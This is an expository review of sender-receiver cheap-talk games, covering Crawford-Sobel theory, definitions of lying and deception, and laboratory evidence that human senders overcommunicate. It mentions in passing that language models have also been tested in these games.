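# Truth-telling and trust in sender-receiver experiments with human and language-model players

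## The game and what theory predicts

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication between two players. The sender knows a fact that the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver reads the message and takes an action, which determines what both players earn. Scholars have applied the model to stock reports, credit ratings, legislative debate and central bank announcements. Experimenters have long run the game in the laboratory with people, paying them according to the outcome. In 2025 and 2026, researchers put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in both roles.

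The philosopher David Lewis introduced sender-receiver games to explain how signals acquire meaning, according to *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017), Blume, Lai and Lim's survey of the experiments. In Lewis's example, a sexton hangs lanterns in a church tower to tell Paul Revere whether the British troops are staying put, setting out by land or setting out by sea. Both men want Revere to act on the truth, so the sexton has no reason to misreport. But advisers often have interests that differ from the listener's, which can give them a reason to misreport.

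Suppose a roofer has inspected a roof and knows what share of it is worn out. The homeowner cannot see the roof and has to decide what share to replace. She wants to replace only the worn part. He wants to sell her somewhat more work than the roof needs, but not far more, because a grossly oversized job would bring complaints. She knows what he wants. In the theory, the worn share is the state, his report to her is the message and the share she replaces is the action. His report is cheap talk, which means that it costs him nothing, it binds no one and she cannot check it.

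The roofer's strategy is a rule for what to say in each state, and the homeowner's strategy is a rule for what to do after each message. The two strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

### The Crawford-Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis of this situation, usually called the Crawford-Sobel model. Experimenters mostly start from a special case. The state s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action a and earns −(a − s)², so she loses the square of the distance between her action and the state. The sender earns −(a − s − b)², so his ideal action is s + b. The bias b measures how far apart the two players' interests are. Both players know b and the payoff rules,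 but only the sender knows s.

When b is 0, the sender can report the state truthfully. When b is above 0, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the homeowner believes what she hears. A roofer who sees that 0.40 of the roof is worn wants her to replace 0.52, and he gets that by reporting 0.52. If she subtracts 0.12 from every report, he gains by adding 0.24 instead. The same problem arises with any way of reporting that lets her work out the state exactly. She would replace exactly the worn share, so a roofer who sees s would do better by sending the message meant for s + b.

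Only coarser communication can survive in equilibrium. Once the homeowner has decided how to respond to each message, the roofer is in effect choosing among her possible actions, and he picks the one nearest to his target, s + b. That target rises with s, so he never switches to a lower action as s increases, and the states at which he picks a given action form an interval.

The actions on the menu cannot be arbitrarily close together either. For any two neighbouring actions, there is a state y at which the sender is indifferent between them, so his target there, y + b, lies halfway between the two. The lower action is the receiver's best guess about states below y, so it cannot exceed y and is at least b below the sender's target. The higher action is equally far above the target. Neighbouring actions are therefore at least 2b apart, and only finitely many fit between 0 and 1.

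Crawford and Sobel proved under much more general assumptions that every equilibrium has this form, with the sender in effect reporting only which interval contains the state. The theorem stands, but their original proof had flaws, which Kono and Kandori repaired in 2021 in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

In the special case the lengths of the intervals follow from a short calculation. Let x, y and z be three boundaries in a row. A receiver who learns that the state lies between x and y chooses the midpoint, (x + y)/2, and one who learns that it lies between y and z chooses (y + z)/2. A sender at the shared boundary y must be indifferent between these actions, so his target is their average:

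y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranging gives z − y = (y − x) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Messages are therefore most precise about low states, where a sender who wants a higher action is more believable, and least precise about high ones.

The lengths must add up to 1. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, then N·L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. The first interval needs a positive length, which requires N(N − 1) to be smaller than 1/(2b), and the largest whole number that satisfies this is

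N = ceiling(−1/2 + 1/2 · sqrt(1 + 2/b))

where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. Once b reaches 1/4, N is 1 and messages can carry no information at all.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the game to test language models, and calculates the exact values for four levels of bias. The last column below gives the normalised mutual information, which measures how informative the message is. The states are sorted into 20 equal bins, and the measure is the share of the uncertainty about the bin that the message removes. Full revelation scores 1 and a message unrelated to the state scores 0.

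| Bias b | Most intervals | Shortest and longest interval | Receiver's expected loss | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 and 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 and 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.0352 | 0.18 |

Even a bias of 0.01, a hundredth of the whole range, destroys almost half of the information.

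### A bias of 0.12, worked through

For b = 0.12 the formula gives 1.60, which rounds up to 2. The first interval has length (1 − 2 × 0.12 × 2)/2 = 0.26, and the second is 0.48 longer, at 0.74. The roofer therefore reports only whether the worn share is below or above 0.26. The homeowner replaces a share of the roof equal to the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.13 for the first and 0.63 for the second.

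A roofer who sees exactly 0.26 wants the homeowner to replace 0.38. She replaces 0.13 after the low message, which is 0.25 too little for him, and 0.63 after the high message, which is 0.25 too much, so he is indifferent between the two, as he must be at the boundary. A roofer who sees 0.10 wants 0.22 and strongly prefers the low message. A roofer who sees 0.30 wants 0.42. The low message misses that by 0.29 and the high one by 0.21, so he sends the high one. No roofer gains by switching messages, and the homeowner cannot gain by changing her action because she is already choosing the best one for what she knows.

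Vague messages leave both players worse off than exact ones would. If the roofer had to report exactly, the homeowner would lose nothing and the roofer would lose b², or 0.0144. In the two-interval equilibrium, her expected loss is 0.0352 and his is 0.0496. His loss exceeds hers by b² in both cases because a homeowner who interprets the messages correctly replaces the right amount on average, whatever he does. Before inspecting the roof, the roofer would therefore be willing to make a binding promise to tell the exact truth. Cheap talk doesn't allow such a promise, and once he had seen the roof he would want to break it.

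The same figures apply to a calibrated receiver, one who has learned from past cases how a sender's messages relate to states and corrects for it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the sender does worse against her by playing the equilibrium than by telling the truth, since he loses 0.0496 a round if he consistently reports only the interval and 0.0144 if he consistently reveals the state. He would still gain from a sudden exaggeration until she adjusted. Reporting intervals is the sender's best response to a receiver who is herself best-responding to those reports, but it can be a poor response to other receivers.

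### Babbling, and which equilibrium to expect

The game always has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the roofer says the same thing in every state and the homeowner replaces half the roof whatever he reports. Neither gains by changing strategy, because his report cannot affect her choice and gives her no information. Her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, more than twice the loss with two intervals. An equilibrium also exists for every number of intervals from one to the maximum, so at b = 0.01 players could transmit any of seven different amounts of information in equilibrium.

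The usual criteria for discarding implausible equilibria restrict what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. Blume and colleagues explain that these criteria do not remove babbling, because a babbling equilibrium can already use every message. Sobel and Crawford favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because both players prefer it before the sender learns the state. A later criterion, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, rejects any equilibrium in which a sender in the lowest state would rather reveal that state. At b = 0.12 it rules out babbling. A roofer who finds the roof in perfect order wants to sell 0.12 of a roof, but under babbling he gets an order for half, and he would rather sell nothing. With two intervals he sells 0.13, which he prefers to revealing that the roof is in perfect order.

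Experimenters can also use the most informative equilibrium as a benchmark, because no equilibrium explains senders who transmit more information than it allows. Senders who transmit less may be playing one of the other equilibria.

### The two-option deception game

Many experiments use a simpler game, in which the receiver chooses between two options. The option that is better for one player is worse for the other, so the sender profits when the receiver picks the wrong one. The best-known version comes from *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005). Only the sender knew what options A and B would pay each player. The sender told the receiver that either A or B would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose. In one of the games in *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2007), the sender could also stay silent.

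When both players know that their interests conflict, and each option is equally likely to be the better one for the receiver, theory predicts that messages carry no information. If the receiver were more likely to choose A after the message "A is better for you" than after "B is better for you", the sender would always lie about which option was better for her. A receiver who understood this would do the opposite of what she was told, which contradicts the assumption that she tends to follow the message. If she instead tended to do the opposite, senders would tell the truth, and she would do better to follow the message. Her choice therefore cannot depend on the message, and with equally likely states that is possible only if the message is uninformative.

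The prediction also implies that senders tell the truth half the time in equilibrium. A sender whose statement carries no information names option A with the same probability in both states. Since the states are equally likely, half of the sender's statements are true, however often he names A. A sender who always lied would reveal as much about the state as one who always told the truth.

Gneezy's own version does not quite meet the conditions for this argument, because his receivers did not know the payoffs and so could not tell that the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. Their best choice depended on what they believed about the sender, which the rules of the game do not specify.

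Kawagoe and Takizawa used a type of game, described by Blume and colleagues, that falls between outright conflict and the graded conflict of the roofer. The two states are equally likely, and a safe third action suits a receiver who has learned nothing. A sender in state A wants the receiver to recognise it, and a sender in state B wants her to mistake it for A. If she believed the statement "I am type A", both would make it, so it would carry no information. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium, even though half of the senders want her to know the truth.

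### Literal truth, informativeness and deception

Experimenters often measure honesty by counting true messages. That count conflates three properties that can vary separately: whether the sender lies, whether the sender deceives the receiver, and how much the message lets the receiver infer. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines the first two separately, and the third comes from the mathematical theory on the previous pages.

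Whether a message is literally true depends only on its words and the state, not on what the listener infers from it. Under Sobel's definition, a message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state as the sender believes it to be, and it is true otherwise. A true message may still fall short of the whole truth, which would name the state exactly. For example, "More than 0.26 of the roof is worn" is true when the figure is 0.40, but it omits the exact figure.

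Informativeness is how much a receiver who knows a sender's habits can infer about the state from a message. It is a property of those habits, not of any single statement. For example, if a roofer always adds 0.12 to the true figure, he never reports the true figure, but a homeowner who knows his habit can recover the state exactly by subtracting 0.12.

In Sobel's account, a message deceives when the sender could have sent another message that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. With only two states, this means that the other message would have led her to give the true state a higher probability. With more states, the definition also requires that her belief after the deceptive message be a blend of the belief she would have held after the other message and some belief that gives the true state zero probability. A sender therefore cannot deceive a receiver who ignores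 messages.

So a lie does not always deceive. Sobel's example is the seller's inflated claim that every buyer expects and discounts. True statements can also deceive. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) describe a receiver who expects exaggeration and corrects for it even when there is none. If every roofer in town adds 0.12 to the true figure, a homeowner who hears a newcomer truthfully report 0.40 will believe 0.28. In the two-option game, a sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what he says can deliberately mislead her by telling the truth.

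Sobel also distinguishes deception from damage. A message damages the receiver if another message would have led her to a better action. In the equilibrium for b = 0.12, a roofer who sees a share of 0.30 truthfully says that it is above 0.26, and the homeowner replaces 0.63. She would have been better off with the low message, which leads her to replace 0.13. The low message would also be better for her in every other state between 0.26 and 0.38. By Sobel's definition, the roofer has damaged her without deceiving her, because her beliefs are correct given what she has heard and the low message would have made her rule out the true state. The survey by Blume and colleagues reports Sobel's definitions but defines deception by the inferior action, and on that wording the roofer would be deceiving her as well.

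These distinctions determine what a count of true messages can test. In a Crawford-Sobel game, senders can use either true or false statements in the same equilibrium. All senders above 0.26 might say "above 0.26" or all might say "the whole roof is gone", and the homeowner would replace 0.63 either way. Sobel shows that this holds for every informative equilibrium of the model, so the theory predicts how informative messages are but not how often they are literally true. In the two-option game with known and opposed interests, the theory does predict how often messages are true, so counting true messages is a fair test.

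### Overcommunication and over-trust

Overcommunication means that messages are more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows. Human senders in the laboratory often overcommunicate. At b = 0.12, senders overcommunicate if a receiver could learn more from their messages than from the equilibrium's two intervals. The roofer who always adds 0.12 overcommunicates as much as possible, even though every message is literally false, because a receiver who knew this could subtract 0.12 and recover the true value. In the two-option game with opposed interests, equilibrium messages convey no information, so senders who tell the truth 70 percent of the time overcommunicate. Senders who tell the truth 30 percent of the time also do, because a receiver who knew their habit could profit by doing the opposite of what they say.

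Over-trust means relying on messages more than a receiver should, and how much she should rely on them depends on the benchmark. One benchmark is equilibrium. In the two-option game, an equilibrium receiver ignores the message, so any tendency to follow it counts as over-trust. The other is the best response to the senders the receiver actually meets. If those senders tell the truth 70 percent of the time, her best response is to follow every message. A receiver who follows 80 percent of them trusts too much by the first benchmark and too little by the second. If only 40 percent of messages are true, the same receiver trusts too much by both.

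The gap between the benchmarks is just as wide in the roofer's case. The roofer always adds 0.12, so he reports 0.52 when 0.40 of the roof needs replacing. A literal receiver, who takes each message at face value, replaces 0.52. She over-trusts by either standard and wastes money. A calibrated receiver subtracts the 0.12 and correctly replaces 0.40, though she too relies on the message far more than she would in any equilibrium.

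## How much truth human senders transmit

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the first direct test of the Crawford-Sobel model with human players. The state was a whole number from 1 to 4, and the receiver tried to match it by choosing a number from the same range. The sender could name one number or a run of neighbouring numbers, so senders could use the kind of interval that the theory predicts. According to Blume and colleagues, four senders and four receivers kept their roles for twelve rounds, with random pairing.

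Dickhaut and colleagues found that messages became less informative as the bias rose. Receivers' actions also matched the state less often, though this difference was weak between neighbouring levels of bias and clear only between levels further apart. Several equilibria fitted the data at a low bias, but none did at higher levels.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, pointed out that trust is hard to recognise in this design. A receiver who ignores the messages and guesses does equally well choosing 2 or 3. If she happens to choose 2 after hearing "2" and 3 after hearing "3", about half of her choices look like those of a receiver who believes everything. Their own experiment, published in 2006 as *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, avoids this problem and has become the standard reference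 for human overcommunication.

### Less information at a higher bias

In Cai and Wang's game, the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. For state s and action a, the receiver earned 110 − 10·|s − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 10·|s + b − a|^1.4, where the bias b was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. The largest bias was half the distance between the lowest and highest states. A receiver who ignored the messages would earn the most on average by choosing 5.

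The three main sessions had 28 or 32 players each, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played 20 to 31 rounds, took the role of sender or receiver at random each round and never had the same partner twice. After each round both players saw the state, the message, the action and the payoffs. Average earnings per session ranged from about $10 to $32, plus $5 for showing up.

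A sender could name one number or several. If he named several, the computer picked one at random and sent it to the receiver, who knew that this could happen. A sender who wanted to say only that the state was 5 or more could instruct the computer to send "5 or 7 or 9".

Cai and Wang measured informativeness by the correlation between the state and the message. It is 1 when messages rise with the state in an exact linear relationship, and 0 when messages are no higher on average in high states than in low ones.

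| Bias | What the most informative equilibrium reveals | Equilibrium correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact state | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | whether the state is at most 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | whether the state is 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The observed correlation falls as the bias rises, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. It is also higher than the equilibrium value at every bias except the smallest.

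The size of the gap depends partly on how Cai and Wang calculated the benchmark. They assumed that a sender who lumps several states together picks one of their numbers at random, which the theory does not require. If senders instead always used one number for the low interval and another for the high one, the equilibrium correlation would be 0.87 at a bias of 1.2 and 0.71 at a bias of 2, and the observed values would exceed it only slightly. At a bias of 4, equilibrium messages do not depend on the state, so the benchmark is zero whichever numbers senders use, and the observed correlation of 0.39 is clear evidence of overcommunication.

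Cai and Wang also ran two sessions with altered rules and smaller penalties for missing the target. In one, 32 players could send a vague message such as "1 or 3" as it stood, without a random draw. In the other, with 48 players, the sender received a signal that was certain to match the state only nine times in ten. The correlations at a bias of 2 were 0.84 and 0.86, well above the benchmark on either calculation. At a bias of 4 they were 0.39 and 0.35, close to the figure from the main sessions.

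### Exaggeration in place of intervals

The table gives the share of messages that receivers got in each state, based on Cai and Wang's counts over 580 rounds with a bias of 4.

| State | "1" | "3" | "5" | "7" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12% | 30% | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 3% | 17% | 11% | 20% | 48% |
| 5 | 2% | 5% | 19% | 13% | 61% |
| 7 | 3% | 7% | 4% | 12% | 73% |
| 9 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 83% |

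The five rows would be identical in a babbling equilibrium. Here they differ, even though most messages were false. Of the 580 messages, 363 overstated the state, 170 were true and 47 understated it. More than half of the true messages came from senders in state 9, who could not claim a higher state. In the other four states, only about one message in six was true.

Many senders seem to have added the bias to the state. The most common message in state 1 was "5", which is what a sender would say if he wanted action 5 and expected the receiver to believe him. In state 5 the most common message was "9", for the same reason. The scale stops at 9, so senders in states 5, 7 and 9 mostly sent "9". A receiver who heard "9" could infer little more than that the state was probably not 1. Low messages were more informative. When the message was "1", the state was 1 in 61 percent of cases.

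Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, describe the same pattern across 25 years of experiments. Messages become less informative as bias increases, as predicted, but senders add an amount to the true state rather than sorting the states into the predicted intervals.

Adding a fixed amount is not a stable strategy, because once the receiver corrects for it, the sender gains by adding more. Minozzi and Woon (2018), in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, trace this process to its end, where every message is the maximum the scale allows and so carries no information. In Cai and Wang's data, 57 percent of messages at a bias of 4 were already "9", the maximum, so the players had moved partway toward that outcome.

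### What the players earned

From average payoffs alone, Cai and Wang's subjects would have seemed to be playing the most informative equilibrium. At a bias of 1.2, senders earned 88.8 points a round (89.5 predicted) and receivers earned 93.5 (95.4 predicted). At a bias of 4, senders earned 36.9 (29.5 predicted) and receivers earned 65.8 (71.6 predicted). The senders' gain and the receivers' loss at a bias of 4 nearly cancel, so the average over both roles was 51.4 points, close to the predicted 50.5.

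More informative messages would have made both players better off if receivers had interpreted them correctly, since vagueness hurts both players in the model. At a bias of 2, the messages contained more information than in equilibrium, but the receivers' actions followed the state less closely, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.71 in equilibrium. At a bias of 4, the actions did follow the state a little, with a correlation of 0.21, but receivers were still worse off. Some of them took exaggerated messages too literally, which benefited the senders.

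Payoffs matched predictions less closely in the session with vague messages, where senders and receivers both earned more than predicted at biases of 1.2 and 2. At a bias of 2, senders averaged 85.8 points instead of the predicted 80.1, and receivers averaged 94.9 instead of 91.1.

### Fewer states

Overcommunication might be a product of the laboratory, because subjects may find the game too complicated to see where their interests lie. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) examined this possibility with 118 students at National Taiwan University, who earned the equivalent of about $29 on average. The students first played 20 rounds with five states, numbered 1 to 5, replicating an earlier experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. They then played 40 rounds with only three states. They kept the same role throughout, except in two rounds when the experimenters swapped the roles to hold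 their attention.

When the bias was zero, senders almost always told the truth. With five states, 8 of 245 messages differed from the state, and with three states, none of 542 did. This makes it unlikely that the false messages in other rounds were mistakes by people who misunderstood the instructions.

In the five-state game, babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is 2, but the correlation between state and message was 0.39, the same as Cai and Wang had found in Los Angeles. In the three-state game, a bias of 1 is enough to rule out informative equilibria, and the correlation was 0.24. Senders in that game came closer to always saying "3", though they said it 83 percent of the time when the state was 3 and only 56 percent when it was 1. A sender in state 1 earned almost as much by sending a lower message.

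Simplicity probably brings people closer to equilibrium, but even with three states, senders transmitted clearly more information than equilibrium predicts. Practice could also explain part of the difference between the games, because everyone played the simpler one second, but the five-state results give little support to this. Practice should have lowered the correlation, yet at a bias of 2 it was 0.38 in the first ten rounds and 0.40 in the last ten.

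In Hsieh and Wang's intermediate case, with five states and a bias of 1, the most informative equilibrium separates state 1 from the rest and gives a correlation of 0.71. The observed correlation was 0.68, so senders did not overcommunicate by this measure. This result and the narrow gaps in Cai and Wang's main sessions suggest that overcommunication is most consistent when interests diverge so far that theory allows no communication. Hsieh and Wang's subjects earned less than predicted at every bias above zero. With five states and a bias of 2, senders averaged 40.6 points against a predicted 49.0, and receivers averaged 78.3 against 80.8.

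### Free text and vague words

The message format may also lead people to exaggerate. Most experiments make the sender pick a number, which is more precise than an equilibrium sender would want to be. A player who wants to reveal only an interval has to randomise among numbers or hope the receiver will understand a code. Adding something to the true number is much easier. If this is why people exaggerate, they should transmit less information when they can write whatever they like.

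Minozzi and Woon tested this in their 2025 paper, using data from 74 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. Senders used a numbered slider in half of the sessions and an empty text box in the other half. Pairs changed at random over 30 rounds, and payment averaged $20.90. The bias was 80 in the first 15 rounds and 40 in the rest, or 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Theory therefore predicts babbling in the first half. In the second half, it allows an equilibrium in which messages reveal only whether the state is above or below −80.

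Many of the written messages contained no number, so Minozzi and Woon compared the state with the receiver's action rather than with the message. The correlation was 0.47 when senders sent numbers and 0.64 when they wrote text. It would have been about 0.37 if everyone had played the most informative equilibrium in both halves. Free text moved play further from this prediction, most clearly at the higher bias. A lower bias still brought actions closer to the state in both conditions. Players earned about 50 cents more on average with text, and most of the gain went to senders at the higher bias.

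The experiment had only three sessions for each kind of message, and a measure based on actions cannot distinguish more revealing senders from more responsive receivers. Still, the results make it hard to attribute overcommunication to the use of numerical messages. An experiment by Wood, summarised by Blume and colleagues, also supports this conclusion. Wood added three vague messages, such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3", to a list of five exact ones, and more information got through. When Cai and Wang let players send vague messages unaltered, they did so in only 157 of 496 rounds.

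In Minozzi and Woon's 2018 experiment, by contrast, senders could say only "High" or "Low". It ran for 60 rounds with 92 people. With a bias of 30, a sender in the most informative equilibrium says "Low" only when the state is below −60. Some senders chose a word after seeing the state, while others had to set a cutoff before seeing it. Minozzi and Woon expected the second group to think harder about how receivers would respond, and so to reveal less.

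Senders who had to report intervals by committing to a cutoff did not choose the intervals theory predicts, and they revealed more than predicted. Their cutoffs averaged close to 0, which divides the range in half and is the most informative split possible with two words. At a bias of 60, where theory predicts babbling, the words depended on the state in both groups, but more strongly among the senders who had to commit to a cutoff. Receivers' actions in that group were also about 12 points closer to the state.

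### Repetition and rival senders

Senders showed little sign of learning to reveal less as they gained experience. Cai and Wang ran a session to test this, with 32 players and 31 rounds at a bias of 4. The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds, 0.47 in rounds 16 to 20 and 0.34 in the last six, so any trend was away from babbling. In Hsieh and Wang's three-state game, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.26 in the first half to 0.22 in the second, still well above zero.

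Players in these experiments saw only the results of their own games, so they had little to learn from. By contrast, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle ran 60 rounds with six senders and six receivers, so each pair met about ten times, and showed everyone a summary of what all the senders had done. According to Cai and Wang, senders in that experiment came to reveal their states less often and receivers became less gullible. But some communication persisted. In a game with three states, senders in the first state still got their best possible outcome in each of the last five rounds, although no equilibrium allows it. Senders in the second state often posed as senders in the first, but not often enough to destroy the receivers' trust.

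The sharpest decline occurred in a two-sender experiment, Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*. Both senders observed the same state and sent messages at the same time to one receiver. Each sender knew his own bias but not his rival's. States ran from −100 to 100 and messages from −150 to 150, so senders could exaggerate even the most extreme state. The experiment ran for 24 or 32 rounds, with new random groups of three in each.

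Senders overcommunicated at first, exaggerating in a way that let receivers do well by averaging the two messages. But the exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. Even so, senders exaggerated less than would have maximized their payoffs, and they responded too little to their own information and to their opponents' past behavior. In another experiment with competing senders, Minozzi and Woon found that play had converged on persistent exaggeration by the last round.

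Rivalry may not be the only cause of the unravelling. The 2016 experiment also hid each sender's bias and gave senders a wider range of messages than states, neither of which Cai and Wang's design did. Still, the 2016 experiment shows that human overcommunication can fade within a few dozen rounds under some conditions.

With several senders, people can also reveal less truth than equilibrium allows. With two senders and a two-dimensional state, theory allows complete honesty at any bias, because each sender shares the receiver's interests along some direction. He can report truthfully along that direction and leave the rest to the other sender. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found full revelation only when the shared directions were the horizontal and vertical axes of the game. When players would have had to rotate the axes to find those directions, senders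 exaggerated in the direction of their own interests, and the receiver learned only part of the truth.

### Truth-telling when interests are opposed

In all these games the sender has some reason to keep the receiver near the truth, since he does not want her to overshoot his target. He has no such reason in the two-option game with opposed interests, where the benchmark is that half of the messages are true.

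Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz used such a game in *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* (2007). In one version, the receiver learned after her choice whether the sender had lied, and could give up her own earnings to punish him. Subjects played both roles, so the experimenters could compare how each person acted as a sender with how they responded to a lie.

Subjects who paid to punish liars told the truth more often than theory predicts when they were senders themselves. Those who let lies go unpunished behaved roughly as predicted when they were senders, so the extra truth-telling came from the punishers.

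## Why human senders reveal more than predicted

The extra truth-telling of the punishers in Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's experiment suggests that they disliked lying. Economists model this dislike as a lying cost, the payoff that a sender will give up to avoid saying something false. A rival explanation is that senders want money, just as the theory assumes, but reason only a few steps ahead and expect receivers to be more trusting than equilibrium receivers are. Either explanation could account for messages that are more informative than the theory predicts, so experimenters have looked for evidence that would distinguish between them.

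### Lying rates as the stakes change

Gneezy varied how much a lie earned the sender and cost the receiver. Option B was always better for the sender and option A for the receiver, so a sender who recommended B was lying. To find out whether truthful senders were honest or merely generous, Gneezy also ran a dictator game with the same payoffs. One player chose between the options and the other had no say, so nobody had to lie to get option B. About 80 percent of senders in the sender-receiver game had expected the receiver to follow their message, so Gneezy carried out each dictator's choice with a probability of 80 percent.

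| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B | Lies divided by dictator choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 0.55 |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 0.40 |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 0.58 |

Senders lied less often when the lie did more harm, and more often when it earned them more. Generosity explains part of this, since dictators also chose B less often when it gained them $1 and cost the other player $10. But in every row, people chose the selfish option far more often when they didn't have to lie to get it.

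Hurkens and Kartik reanalysed these data in *Would I Lie to You?* (2009). If the dictators' choices show what share of senders preferred option B, the last column estimates the share of those senders who were willing to lie for it. The three ratios are close enough that Hurkens and Kartik could not reject the simple hypothesis that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie brings. Under this hypothesis, the stakes would affect how many people want option B, but not how many of those people will lie to get it. The data do not establish the hypothesis, because a moderate response to the stakes could go undetected in samples of this size.

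### When a lie pays

Suppose option B pays the sender g more than option A, and the receiver follows his message with probability p. If he truthfully recommends A, he gets B only when she goes against his advice, which happens with probability 1 − p. If he lies, he gets B with probability p. Lying therefore raises his chance of getting B by 2p − 1, and a sender with lying cost c gains from it when

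(2p − 1)g > c

At p = 0.8, lying raises the sender's expected payoff by 60 cents when g is $1 and by $6 when g is $10. A sender who would give up $2 to avoid lying would lie only in the second case. If a sender also cares about the receiver, g is smaller by however much her loss bothers him. When p is below one half, lying lowers his expected payoff, so even a sender with no scruples tells the truth, because he expects her to do the opposite of what he says.

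However, lying costs do not always make messages more informative. Suppose both players know that their interests are opposed, the gain is $10 and every sender has a lying cost of $2. If receivers ignored the messages, every sender would tell the truth. Receivers would then do better to follow the messages, but if they did, every sender would lie. In equilibrium, senders must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, which requires receivers to follow messages with probability p = 0.6, more often than without the lying cost. Half of the messages are still true, so receivers learn nothing from them.

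The same reasoning applies when only some senders refuse to lie at any of the stakes offered. As long as they are a minority, the other senders can lie often enough to bring the share of true messages back down to half. In Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's experiment, the punishers' honesty made it worthwhile for receivers to trust messages, but the non-punishers did not lie more to exploit that trust. An aversion to lying can explain the punishers' behaviour, but not why the non-punishers gave up the money they could have earned by lying more.

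In the roofer's game, lying costs affect informativeness more directly. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) showed in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* that they can make full revelation an equilibrium. Suppose the cost of a lie is k times the square of the distance between the report and the truth, and there is no upper limit on what the roofer can report. He adds d to the true share, and the homeowner, who knows this, subtracts d. Her action then falls short of his target by b. If he exaggerated slightly more, he would gain at a rate of 2b from moving her action towards his target and lose at a rate of 2kd from the larger lie. The two balance when

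d = b/k

With a bias of 0.12 and k = 0.5, the roofer always adds 0.24, and the homeowner recovers the true share exactly by subtracting 0.24. Every report is false, but the reports are informative because the lying cost stops him from exaggerating further. The steady exaggeration that Cai and Wang found is therefore not evidence against lying costs.

### The level-k ladder

Limited reasoning also produces exaggeration. In a level-k model, each player best-responds to an opponent who reasons one step less, and the sequence begins with a sender who tells the truth. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, worked out the steps for the five-state game that Hsieh and Wang later replicated. States, messages and actions all run from 1 to 5, and a sender with a bias of 2 wants the receiver's action to be two above the state.

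A level-0 sender reports the state, and a level-0 receiver follows the message. A level-1 sender expects this receiver, so he names the action he wants. He says "3" in state 1, "4" in state 2 and "5" in every higher state, since 5 is the highest message. A level-1 receiver expects this sender, so she chooses 1 after "3" and 2 after "4". After "5" the state could be 3, 4 or 5, so she chooses 4.

A level-2 sender expects the receiver to make these corrections, so he exaggerates more. In state 2 he wants action 4, which he can get only by saying "5". In state 1 he wants action 3, but "4" and "5" would each lead to an action one away from it. Wang and colleagues assign him "4". A level-2 receiver therefore takes "4" to mean state 1 and chooses action 4 after "5". A level-3 sender in state 1 can then get either action 1 or action 4. Since 4 is closer to the 3 he wants, he says "5" in this state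 too, and the messages no longer carry any information.

| Sender | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" |
| Level 1 | "3" | "4" | "5" | "5" | "5" |
| Level 2 | "4" | "5" | "5" | "5" | "5" |
| Level 3 | "5" | "5" | "5" | "5" | "5" |

Senders reach babbling, the only equilibrium at this bias, after three steps. If some stop earlier, messages still depend on the state, mostly overstate it, and are more informative about low states than high ones. With a larger bias, senders reach the top of the scale in fewer steps, so messages become less informative, as in equilibrium. Cai and Wang, who first used this model to explain overcommunication, found all these patterns. At their largest bias, the most common message was the level-1 message in state 1 and the level-2 message in state 3.

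The model works only if players start from the literal meaning of messages, and it does not explain why they do. If level-0 senders spoke at random, level-0 receivers would ignore them and nobody would have a reason to exaggerate. The model also does not explain why a particular sender is at level 0. A sender who always tells the truth may not have thought about the receiver at all, or may have thought about her carefully and refused to lie.

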